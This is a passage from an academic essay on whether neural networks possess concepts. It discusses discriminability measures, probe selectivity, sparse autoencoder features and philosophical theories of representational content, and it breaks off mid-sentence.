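Every picture in the 2022 experiment belonged to one of the 18 classes, and the probes always had to choose from a fixed list, so the experiment couldn't show whether the detector for OVAL stays inactive when the input is a photograph of an egg carton or a page of text. The experiment also used a probe's success at sorting as the sign that a representation has a concept. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor attacks a similar view, that concepts are abilities to sort and infer. He thinks that having a concept *C* is being able to think about *C*s "as such". If Fodor is right, a probe may still be a useful detector, but we would need other evidence that it has detected a concept. The `is_causal` test might have provided that evidence, but no network passed it.

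On intentional structure, all these tests take the correct answer from the experimenters. `gt_label` defines what a dax is before the network sees one, so the tests can count departures from the label but can't discover what the network's own representation is about. Freiesleben mentions a related problem with concept vectors. If basketballs are the only orange things in a data set, a direction that seems to stand for basketballs may stand for orange. The tests also don't measure how a representation presents its object. Fodor held that WATER and H2O are different concepts with the same content, and that the difference is in the head. The experiment couldn't reveal a difference like that because no two of its 18 classes contained the same pictures.

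`is_causal` and Freiesleben's functional role both concern causal role. Causal content is absent from these tests, and Shani's list has no separate operation for it. The picture experiment could hardly have included it, because nothing about being oval causes anything to be horizontal. The combinations in that experiment were also simple conjunctions, as Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge, and many human combinations are more than that. Keil and Wilson give the example of an arctic bicycle. People expect it to have studded tyres because they think about what ice does to a wheel, although studded tyres are not typical of bicycles or of arctic things.

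Keil and Wilson also point out that nearly every tyre people see is black, yet even young children regard the colour as irrelevant to being a tyre. They suggest that a property is often central to a concept because of its causal importance rather than its frequency. In the version of the experiment with red daxes, Lovering and Pavlick decided that colour didn't matter. The network couldn't work that out, because neither colour nor shape has any effects in a world of daxes and blicks.

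## Discriminability: telling instances of a concept from everything else

Discriminability is the easiest of the three properties to measure, but a good score is weak evidence of concept possession if the alternatives are few or easy to rule out. The dax experiment, for example, gave its probes only a short list of options. Philosophers also disagree about whether having a concept requires the ability to tell its instances from everything else.

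### Thermostats, pigeons and self-correction

"Discriminating" can mean responding differently to different things, sorting them reliably, recognising something as an instance of a kind, or noticing one's own sorting mistakes.

A thermostat responds differently to warm and cold rooms, but few people would credit it with the concept COLD. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip would bend the same way if someone held an ice cube against it, and the thermostat has no mechanism for registering this as a mistake about the room.

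In the 1960s the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at photographs that contained people. The birds learned to do this reliably, even with photographs they had never seen. Herrnstein's laboratory later got similar results with pictures of trees, water and fish underwater, which the pigeons could not have known from their own lives. No simple physical property, such as brightness, separated the right pictures from the wrong ones, but the pigeons may have been responding to some mixture of shapes and colours that people in photographs tend to share.

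Recognising something as an instance of a kind takes more than reliable sorting. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which decaying corpses give off. They will also carry out a live ant that an experimenter has daubed with the acid. These ants normally separate the dead from the living well enough, but they apparently recognise the acid. Allen and Hauser (1991) used this case to argue that having a concept requires a representation that isn't tied to the perceptual cue an animal uses to pick out instances.

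The philosopher Colin Allen later looked for evidence of such representations that researchers could collect without relying on language. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), he proposed that it is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an animal that meets three conditions:

- It systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs.
- It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
- It can learn to discriminate better because it detects them.

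Allen reasoned that to notice an error, an animal must compare what it perceives now with an internal standard that represents the world independently of what it is perceiving. He offered his conditions as evidence of having a concept, not as a definition. He compared them to blood on a man's socks, which can be a good reason to suspect him of murder although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a murderer. That comparison seems too modest, because noticing that one has misapplied a concept is close to what many people mean by having it, whereas bloody socks have nothing to do with what murder is.

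Nearly any image classifier meets Allen's condition about sorting. Its sorting also improves after errors during training, but the training procedure, not the network, detects those errors by comparing the network's outputs with labels that people supplied. A language model comes closer to detecting its own errors when it rereads its answer and withdraws it without being told that it was wrong. It is debatable whether an improvement that lasts for only one conversation counts as learning.

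### Whether a thinker must be able to tell instances apart

Gareth Evans, who proposed the generality constraint, also held that to think about a particular object, a person must be able to distinguish it from all other things. He called this Russell's Principle. *Understanding Evans* (Grush, 2018) describes several ways to satisfy it. A thinker might perceive the object and be able to work out where it is, be able to recognise it, or know a description that only it fits. Evans imagined a man who once saw two indistinguishable steel balls and now believes exactly the same things about each. If the man claims to be thinking about just one of them, it is hard to say what would make his claim true.

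Gersel, in *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects*, reports that the principle has few followers and that critics have repeatedly accused Evans of giving no argument for it. Gersel thinks Evans did have an argument, and that readers have wrongly taken the principle as an account of what fixes the reference of a thought. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, objects that the principle is too demanding. If a lecturer tells novices that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher, they can then use the name to ask questions about Hume, and it would be odd to deny that they are thinking about him. Evans accepted that the students can refer to Hume but denied that this is enough for thinking about him. Sainsbury rejects that distinction. Grush defends it, arguing that someone can use a word without having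 any idea how to think about its referent, as when she repeats a sentence in a language she doesn't know.

Russell's Principle concerns particular objects, but there is a similar view about concepts of kinds and properties. Christopher Peacocke held that each concept has possession conditions, which specify what a thinker must do or be disposed to do to have it. To have the concept AND, a thinker must find three inferences compelling because of their form: from "*p* and *q*" to *p*, from "*p* and *q*" to *q*, and from *p* together with *q* to "*p* and *q*". Fodor, who set out to refute the whole approach, takes the equivalent condition for an observational concept such as RED to be the ability to sort red things from others. The condition is attractive because it is hard to see why someone's concept would count as RED if she applied "red" to things at random.

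Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, gives the best-known counterexample. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he says his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" applied to beeches. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Many people buy, sell and wear gold, but only a few know how to test whether something is gold, and everyone else relies on them. Similarly, Putnam's word "elm" applied to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could identify them.

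Shea would call what Putnam calls his concept a conception. Putnam had the same conception of both trees, little more than "common deciduous tree", but two concepts, ELM and BEECH. He could wonder whether the elm in the park was really a beech, which he couldn't do with a single concept. So someone can have a concept without being able to tell its instances from those of a similar one. A follower of Evans could reply that Putnam was able to talk about elms but not to think about them. That reply is hard to accept, because it implies that most people can't think about most of the trees, metals and diseases they can name. But Putnam could presumably tell an elm from a goldfish, so his example doesn't show that someone can have a concept without any ability to discriminate.

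Fodor argues that no sorting requirement can be right, however weak it is. Some dogs are too far away for anyone to see, and some might look so much like cats that no human could tell the difference. If having DOG meant being able to tell any dog from anything else, "then only God has the concept DOG". The requirement therefore has to be weakened to recognising typical dogs in good conditions. But abilities of that kind don't combine as concepts do, which Fodor illustrates with an invented species, the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are best recognised in daylight and night-fliers at night, so a person could have both abilities and still be unable to recognise a night-flying bluebird. Yet nearly anyone who can think about blue things and about night-fliers can think about things that are both.

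His other main argument is that a sorting requirement is circular. Suppose dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept BARKER but not DOG could then sort dogs from non-dogs perfectly. To find out which concept she is using, we would have to know how she would sort a silent dog or a barking fox, and that depends on what she is sorting by. (Even this wouldn't separate concepts that apply to the same things in every possible case.) Fodor concludes that sorting shows possession of DOG only when a person sorts things as dogs, which she can do only if she already has the concept.

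Even if Fodor is right, discriminability can be evidence of concept possession, and his example suggests how to strengthen that evidence. Researchers who suspect that a network identifies dogs by their barking should test it on silent dogs and barking foxes. If they suspect that it identifies fish by anglers' fingers, they should show it fish that nobody is holding.

### Scoring a detector

Here, a detector is any unit, direction or probe that counts as either active or inactive on each input. Each result is one of four kinds: a true positive (TP), where the detector is active on an instance of the concept; a false positive (FP), where it is active on a non-instance; a false negative (FN), where it is inactive on an instance; or a true negative (TN), where it is inactive on a non-instance.

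Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs contain skunks, and that a skunk detector is active for 95 per cent of those and inactive for 95 per cent of the rest. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain skunks, and the detector is active for 95 of them. It is also active for 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. So only 95 of its 590 activations, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

| Measure | Formula | Skunk detector |
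|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16% |
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 28% |
| Overlap | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 16% |
| d-prime | *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity) | 3.29 |

Precision depends on how common the concept is. If *p* is the proportion of inputs that contain it, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

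precision = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

With equal numbers of skunks and non-skunks, the same detector would have a precision of 95 per cent. Researchers often test probes on balanced sets like this, although almost every concept is rare in ordinary text and pictures. With its sensitivity unchanged, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.95 per cent to reach the same precision when *p* is 1 per cent.

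Most detectors produce a continuous number, and a researcher chooses the threshold above which they count as active. D-prime, a measure from the psychology of perception, is meant to be independent of that choice. If the detector's values for skunks and non-skunks form two bell curves of equal width, d-prime is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. If the researcher raises the threshold until only 0.05 per cent of non-skunks exceed it, sensitivity falls to 50 per cent and precision rises to 91 per cent, but d-prime is still 3.29. The effect of the threshold on precision matters because researchers often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Nearly all of those might contain skunks even if most of the inputs that activate the feature at all do not.

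Linear separability concerns a whole layer instead of a single detector. Two sets of activations are linearly separable if there is a direction **w** and a number *b* such that **w** · **x** + *b* is positive for every **x** in one set and negative for every **x** in the other. Separability is weak evidence when there are few examples and many dimensions. In a space of *n* dimensions, a hyperplane can divide *n* + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on a single hyperplane. Someone who labelled 200 sentences at random could therefore expect to separate them perfectly in a layer with 1,024 units. Separability is substantial evidence only if the same boundary also classifies new inputs correctly.

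Network dissection uses the overlap score. For each unit *k*, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the pictures. They enlarged the unit's map of activations to the size of each picture *x* and marked the region *M*ₖ(*x*) where it exceeded the threshold. If *L*(*x*) is the region that people had labelled with the concept, the score over all the pictures is:

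overlap = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

The threshold limits how high a unit can score. If sky fills 5 per cent of the total area and a unit marks only 0.5 per cent of the total area, the unit can't score above 10 per cent for sky, even if every point it marks is sky. Low scores for large things are therefore partly due to the method, although the threshold doesn't explain why a unit is often active in the wrong places.

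### Concepts as sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, build a general theory on the same idea of overlap. They treat a concept as a set of data points, the activations a network produces for the concept's instances. A sparse autoencoder feature also picks out a set, the points at which it is active. On this view, learning a concept means getting the two sets to match. The theory identifies a concept with its extension, so it can't distinguish two concepts that apply to exactly the same inputs.

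A concept may need several features. Zhang and colleagues count a combination of features as active only when all of them are, so its set is the intersection of theirs. Let *C* be the concept and *θ* the set for the chosen combination. They define three grades of learning:

- Detection: *θ* contains all of *C*, apart perhaps from points with zero probability. It may contain anything else as well.
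- Separation: within the data, *θ* contains all of *C* and nothing else. If the match is imperfect, the error is the probability that a data point belongs to one set but not the other.
- Approximation: *θ* matches *C* across the whole space of possible activations, including regions where there are no data, with an error of at most *ε*.

Detection is a very low standard, since a feature that is active for every input detects every concept. The error measure for separation can also make a useless detector look good when the concept is rare. The skunk detector above has an error of 5 per cent, but a detector that is never active would have an error of only 1 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the skunks. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in most of their experiments by using F1, on which a detector that is never active scores zero.

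Their main results concern autoencoders in which each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For a finite set of data, a single feature can separate *C* from the rest if and only if the hull of *C* doesn't touch the hull of the other points. A combination of features can do it if and only if the hull of *C* contains none of the other points. For example, if badgers, cats and raccoons surround a tight cluster of skunks, one flat boundary can't separate the skunks from the other animals, but several together can. If some badgers lie among the skunks, no number of flat boundaries can separate them.

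For approximation, the theory gives a bound on the error when *m* features enclose a concept in *r* dimensions:

error ≤ mismatch between *C* and *K* + *A* × *m*^(−2/(*r* − 1))

Here *K* is a smooth convex region chosen to resemble *C*, and *A* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. Adding features makes the boundary fit more tightly, but the improvement is slow in high dimensions. Halving the last term takes twice as many features in 3 dimensions and about 180 times as many in 16. Another result limits how many concepts an autoencoder can represent if each needs its own combination of features. With 1,000 features and at most two per concept, the limit is 500,500. These results describe what suitable features could do, but training may not find them.

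The experiments tested the features that trained autoencoders find. On artificial two-dimensional data, one feature perfectly isolated a cluster at the edge. For a surrounded cluster, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven. These figures come from the best of ten training runs. On photographs, combining five features raised the score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. On sentences from restaurant and shop reviews, combining three features raised the score for one-star reviews only from 0.54 to 0.59. Each extra feature excludes some wrong inputs but may also exclude right ones, so adding features eventually lowers the score.

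Zhang and colleagues also trained autoencoders after removing the photographs of tench. In the type of autoencoder that keeps only the few strongest features active, the best score for tench fell from 0.98, for a single feature, to 0.80, for a combination of features learned from other classes. So a network's activations can support a fairly good detector for something even when the autoencoder has no feature for it.

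The match was much worse in a language model, Gemma-2-2B, where the task was to identify the first letter of about 169,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) in its vocabulary. A simple probe found the letter with 96 per cent accuracy, so the information was in the model. For each letter, the researchers took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. Across 36 autoencoders, only 5 per cent of these features matched the letter reasonably well. The one for *b*, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The features seemed to respond to something like "this letter occurs near the start".

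### When the probe does the learning

A probe may succeed even if the network never learned the concept, because a flexible classifier can learn the distinction itself when given enough examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this called a control task. They studied probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

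They applied this to ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe and a small neural network both labelled parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. On the random labels, the linear probe was 26 percentage points worse, whereas the small network was less than 5 points worse. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech was therefore much stronger evidence about ELMo.

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already had the activations. The message is short if the activations make the distinction easy to learn, whereas random labels need a long one even when a probe eventually gets them right. The same year, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes, arguing that measuring how much information the activations contain requires the best probe available. But activations can't contain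 more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. The pixels of a photograph also already contain everything needed to tell a skunk from a badger. It therefore seems better to measure discriminability by how easily a probe can extract the information, so any score has to come with a description of the probe.

Researchers can also avoid training a probe. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses information theory to score how individual neurons respond to single concepts. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for exploring such scores, calculates a p-value for each neuron-concept pair to indicate whether the result could easily be due to chance. With thousands of neurons and hundreds of concepts, many pairs will have low p-values by chance, so anyone searching them needs to correct for the number of pairs.

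### Features that change with the autoencoder

Feature splitting is one sign that the features of a sparse autoencoder depend on how researchers train it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of the smallest version of GPT-2. They added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones and checked whether the smaller ones reproduced the layer's activations more accurately. Some features improved accuracy because they carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while others reduced it because they duplicated information it already had.

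A larger autoencoder may combine concepts that a smaller one represents separately. Leask and colleagues found a feature for Einstein that they could break down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. To see how this might happen, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A large one might learn nine, one for each combination. Training favours this because only one feature then has to be active at a time, but the autoencoder may no longer have a feature for BLUE. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

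The features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting values as well as its size. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders of the same size on the same data, changing only those values. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. Language models arrange some things along curves or surfaces. The days of the week, for instance, lie roughly on a circle. An autoencoder may cover the circle with features that each respond to one part of it. Because the circle can be divided in many ways, two runs could produce different features that describe the same activations equally well.

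If someone decides that a network has SKUNK when an autoencoder finds a feature with an F1 score above 0.9, the verdict might change from one autoencoder run to the next even though the network hasn't. Finding one such feature is still evidence that the activations separate skunks from other things, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that they don't, as the experiment with tench showed.

### Which rivals count

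Shani's discrimination function includes a term for a rival concept, and a discriminability score likewise depends on which rivals a researcher includes. For example, in the letter experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to write a short rule for each feature and then use the rule to identify more of the feature's tokens. A rule for the *b* feature scored 0.93 on a sample with a fixed number of tokens from each group, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Tokens outside the feature's set were far more common in the vocabulary than in the sample, so an overly broad rule could produce many more false positives.

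In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) deliberately varied which categories they contrasted. Using 100 sentences from each category, they divided the average distance between the activations of two categories by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means that sentences are, on average, no closer to others in their own category than to those in the other. For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was about 1.4 in the language model GPT-OSS-20B and 1.5 in BERT, an older model. For hate speech and other tweets, it was 1.01 in both. Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation declines as the distinction becomes more ambiguous to people.

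There are three reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. BERT separated information security from the theory of computation slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare, and we would expect the opposite if closeness of subject were decisive. The tweets also all came from one collection, so they were alike in style, whereas Shakespeare's English differs from a computer scientist's in much more than subject. Finally, the ratio averages over every dimension of the activations. If there were 1,024 independent dimensions that all varied equally, and only one separated two categories as well as the skunk detector does, with a d-prime of 3.29, the ratio of straight-line distances would be about 1.003. A probe could therefore find hate speech reliably even when the ratio is near 1.

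Ponde and colleagues also found that image networks separate things that people would group together. Photographs of roads in Turkey and India produced noticeably different patterns of activation, while photographs of sleeping and standing cats produced nearly the same pattern. Whether the difference between the roads counts as a failure depends on what the network is for, but it does mean that a ROAD detector built from photographs of Indian roads may not work in Turkey.

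If every possible rival counted, only Fodor's God could pass the test. But if the experimenter can choose any rivals, a network can score highly on SKUNK by telling skunks from teapots. Zhang and colleagues' distinction between separation and approximation still leaves the researcher with a choice. Separation takes its rivals from the data set. Approximation also counts regions with no data, and the researcher must decide how much weight to give them. In one of their tests, requiring combinations of features to exclude artificial points outside the data led to more errors on real photographs.

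For many concepts, the division of linguistic labour means that we can reasonably let experts choose the rivals. Botanists know which trees people confuse with elms, so a demanding test of ELM would include beeches, even though Putnam, who could not tell the two apart, would have failed it. A network that failed might have the concept as much as he did, so the test measures expertise as much as possession. Hate speech has no such experts, and even trained annotators often disagree about particular examples, so it is unclear which tweets belong among the rivals.

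All of these tests start from a concept that people already have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, allows that a network may have concepts that humans have no name for. The feature that detected the letter *b* poorly might detect "*b* near the start" very well. Its activations on "getBean" would then be correct, and the researchers would have scored it against the wrong list of instances.

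## Intentional structure as being about something

Zhang and colleagues could count the *b* feature's activation on "getBean" as a mistake only because they had decided the feature was about tokens beginning with *b*. A state's content is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is wrong.

A researcher can know exactly which units in a network are involved in a representation and still not know what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's forum post for people who study networks, gives the example of an image classifier that might represent dogs or just fluffy-looking things.

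### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests one direction in an image network on 10,000 photographs of animals. The direction is active on 95 of 100 skunks, 60 of 100 black cats with a white stripe, and none of the other 9,800 animals. The activations on the 60 cats are errors if the direction is about skunks, but correct if it is about skunks-or-striped-cats. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor used it in the 1980s against theories on which a state is about whatever reliably causes it, because on those theories every regular mistake counts as a correct application of a broader concept.

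Measures of correlation favour the broader concept too. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information to define what a state carries information about. For a state *R* and a candidate content *z*, it is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*)

*H*(*R*) is the entropy of *R*, the average surprise, in bits, of learning whether the direction is active. *H*(*R* | *z*) is the average surprise that remains once we know whether *z* is present. In the example, the direction carries 0.06 bits of information about skunks and 0.10 bits about skunks-or-striped-cats. The maximum is *H*(*R*), about 0.12 bits, which the direction reaches if *z* is "whatever activates this direction". A theory that chose the content with the most information would therefore choose one that the direction could never misrepresent.

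Yetman notes that mutual information is also symmetrical. If the direction carries information about skunks, skunks carry the same amount of information about the direction. Aboutness is not symmetrical, because even if the direction is about skunks, skunks are not about the network.

The problem arises with real features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one that researchers found in the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would do the same, so the researchers checked what activated this one most strongly and found that only the Golden Gate Bridge did. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could still activate it weakly. A weak response to another bridge might be a small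 mistake or a correct indication that the bridge resembles the Golden Gate, and the measurements would be the same in either case.

### Aeroplanes and shiny tubes

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) raises a related worry about network dissection. Bau and colleagues had found units that responded to aeroplanes in a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. They concluded that the network had learned the concept of an aeroplane along the way. Räz objects that the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane, since both occupy the same region of the picture.

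Räz compares this with Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of reference. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". Pointing at rabbits won't settle which, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts.

The aeroplane is an easier case than the rabbit. Pictures of a wooden biplane and of a steel pipe with bars across it would show whether the unit responds to aeroplanes or to shiny tubes. No picture could separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because any picture of one is also a picture of the other. For the same reason, choosing between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" would never change which activations count as mistakes, so someone who only wants to measure mistakes can probably ignore the choice.

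In practice, it is hard to think of the right pictures. Network dissection matches units to concepts from a fixed list, so the best match may be wrong if the right concept isn't on the list. Testing with concept activation vectors lets researchers define a concept by supplying examples of it and random counterexamples, then finds the direction that best separates the two sets. But the examples are only a small part of the concept's extension, and many other concepts fit them equally well.

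Räz recommends checking whether different methods find the same concept, and testing the methods on artificial pictures with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures. Artificial pictures seem more useful here than checking for agreement, because researchers can design them to separate tubes from aeroplanes. If every aeroplane in the data is a shiny tube, two methods can agree perfectly without showing whether the concept they found is about aeroplanes or shiny tubes.

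### Five kinds of theory

Philosophers have proposed several relations that might determine what a state is about. Each suggests something different to measure in a network.

On informational theories, a state is about what it correlates with in certain circumstances. Fred Dretske proposed that only correlations during learning count, so later responses to other things are errors. This suits networks, because training usually has a definite end and researchers can measure mutual information on the training data alone. Fodor objected that if a striped cat had turned up during learning, it would have activated the state too, and it is hard to see why its chance absence should matter.

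His own solution was that cats activate SKUNK only because skunks do, whereas skunks would activate it even if cats didn't. In principle, researchers could test this by retraining copies of a network to break one link and checking whether the other survives. But if both animals activate the direction through their stripes, this asymmetry may not exist.

Causal-historical theories explain what a representation is about by where it came from. On Saul Kripke's account of names, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who named him, even if later speakers have false beliefs about him. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply a theory of this kind to AI. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her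 creditworthiness. The network's history is a promising answer, because the programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores that human assessors had given. With different training, the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation, so its basic design can't be the answer.

Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends on facts outside the system. They think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings and must be made more abstract to apply to AI. They suggest favouring theories that maximise the knowledge of the people who interpret the system.

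To use a causal-historical theory, a researcher would trace the sources of the training data. The usual objection is that the data can be traced back to too many things. A photograph of a skunk is also a photograph of a mammal and of a striped animal. SmartCredit's training scores can be traced back to both the creditworthiness of past applicants and the assessors' opinions of it, and the history alone doesn't determine which of these "550" is about. The theory is even harder to apply to hidden states. When Lucie asks what a number in the middle of the network means, the bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

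According to teleosemantic theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of carrying information about. This function usually comes from a history of selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) gives the example of a frog. If a type of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs represents flies. If a speck of dirt triggers it, the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. For a network, researchers could study versions saved during training to find out what information made a feature useful.

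A well-known objection is that the frogs would have done just as well by detecting small, dark, moving things, if nearly all of those were flies. Selection can't distinguish between properties that always went together. Critics also complain that these theories rely too much on history. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained network, the two networks would behave identically, but according to these theories only the trained one would have states about anything.

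Theories of structural correspondence start from maps. A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances between places, and relations among a network's states might likewise correspond to relations among things. Yetman describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples pairing colour names with numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the codes were shuffled at random. When Patel and Pavlick instead rotated the colours, so that every name had the wrong code but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36 per cent.

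This is good evidence that the model could use the structure of the colours. It also illustrates the main objection to these theories. If a rotated set of codes fits as well as the real one, structure alone can't determine which point in the space is about red.

Functional-role theories hold that a state's content depends on what the state does, including which inferences and actions it leads to. SKUNK might be about skunks because it leads to thoughts of bad smells and a tendency to keep one's distance. Researchers can alter a state and check whether the effects are appropriate to skunks. One objection is that if every inference matters, hardly any two people share the concept, because hardly any two have exactly the same beliefs about skunks. That would violate Fodor's condition that concepts are public.

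Another objection is that relations among symbols may not connect those symbols to anything in the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since each definition would only lead to more meaningless symbols.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models meet key conditions of the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. If so, we may be able to conclude that a model represents something without choosing among these theories, but we would still need to choose one to say what it represents, because they can assign different contents to the same state.

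### Whether training gives states a standard of correctness

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models escape from Harnad's dictionary. Their argument combines correlation with a history of selection, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because this information helped the system.
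2. Some states of language models carry information about the world, because the people who wrote the training text were interacting with the world.
3. Training is a kind of selection. It preserves states that help the model succeed.
4. Success sometimes depends on how the world is, for example when developers reward a model for true answers.
5. So training preserves some states because they carry information about the world, and carrying it is their function.
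6. A state that has a function can fail to perform it, and this kind of failure is a misrepresentation.

If the premises are true, some of a model's states are about the world and can be right or wrong about it, whether or not anyone interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the model understands anything.

Premise 2 conflicts with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It knows nothing about coconuts, so its messages about them seem to have no meaning of their own. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned about it from others. This is a good reply to the claim that indirect contact is never enough, but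 people who learn about uranium from books have had direct contact with many other things, and a model trained on text has had none. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference.

The support for premise 4 comes mainly from fine-tuning, a later stage of training. In a common version, people rank a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers they would prefer. Developers often tell the raters to favour factual accuracy, but raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If they share a false belief, a state that tracks the belief will lead to more reward than one that tracks the truth. Where their beliefs are true, both states will lead to equal reward. As with the frog, the training history is therefore compatible with more than one function, such as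 tracking the truth or tracking what raters believe.

Coelho Mollo and Millière see theories of content as scientific explanations rather than metaphysics, so they think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. That seems fair if the aim is to show that some states are about the world. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to count a direction's mistakes, because the count depends on which content the direction has.

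They also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can be enough in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can more efficiently track the situation than memorise the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed states that encode which squares are empty, which belong to the current player and which belong to the opponent. When researchers altered these states, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

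Yetman reports that 99.98 per cent of the network's moves were legal even when its training left out a quarter of the game tree, so it can't have relied on memorised games. Othello's fixed board and exact rules make it fairly clear what the network's states track. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that ordinary text has no such rules.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* agrees that representations need functions but denies that training supplies them. On this view, AI systems are artefacts, and their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them for. A component's function is whatever it contributes to the system's purpose, even if the engineers don't know that it makes this contribution. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. According to the paper, forming these plates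 was the minerals' function, although the Romans didn't know about the plates.

This account fits the way engineers work, because they mostly want to know why a system fails at its current job. But it implies that a state's content can change while the network stays the same. Suppose a farmer uses a skunk classifier to keep all black-and-white animals away from the hens. If the classifier's skunk direction responds to a striped cat, the response is correct for the farmer's purpose, but it would be a mistake in a wildlife survey. The account therefore makes contents depend on outside users, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted contents that don't depend on outside interpreters.

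Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects teleosemantics as a solution to grounding in language models. Cojocariu holds that organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but doesn't create it. If that is right, selection during training is the wrong kind of history to provide grounding, and it is hard to see how any measurement of a network's activations could show that they are about something.

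### When a state counts as a representation

In machine learning, people often call any state between input and output a representation. Yetman proposes something stricter. A state *R* of a system *S* represents *z* if it meets four conditions:

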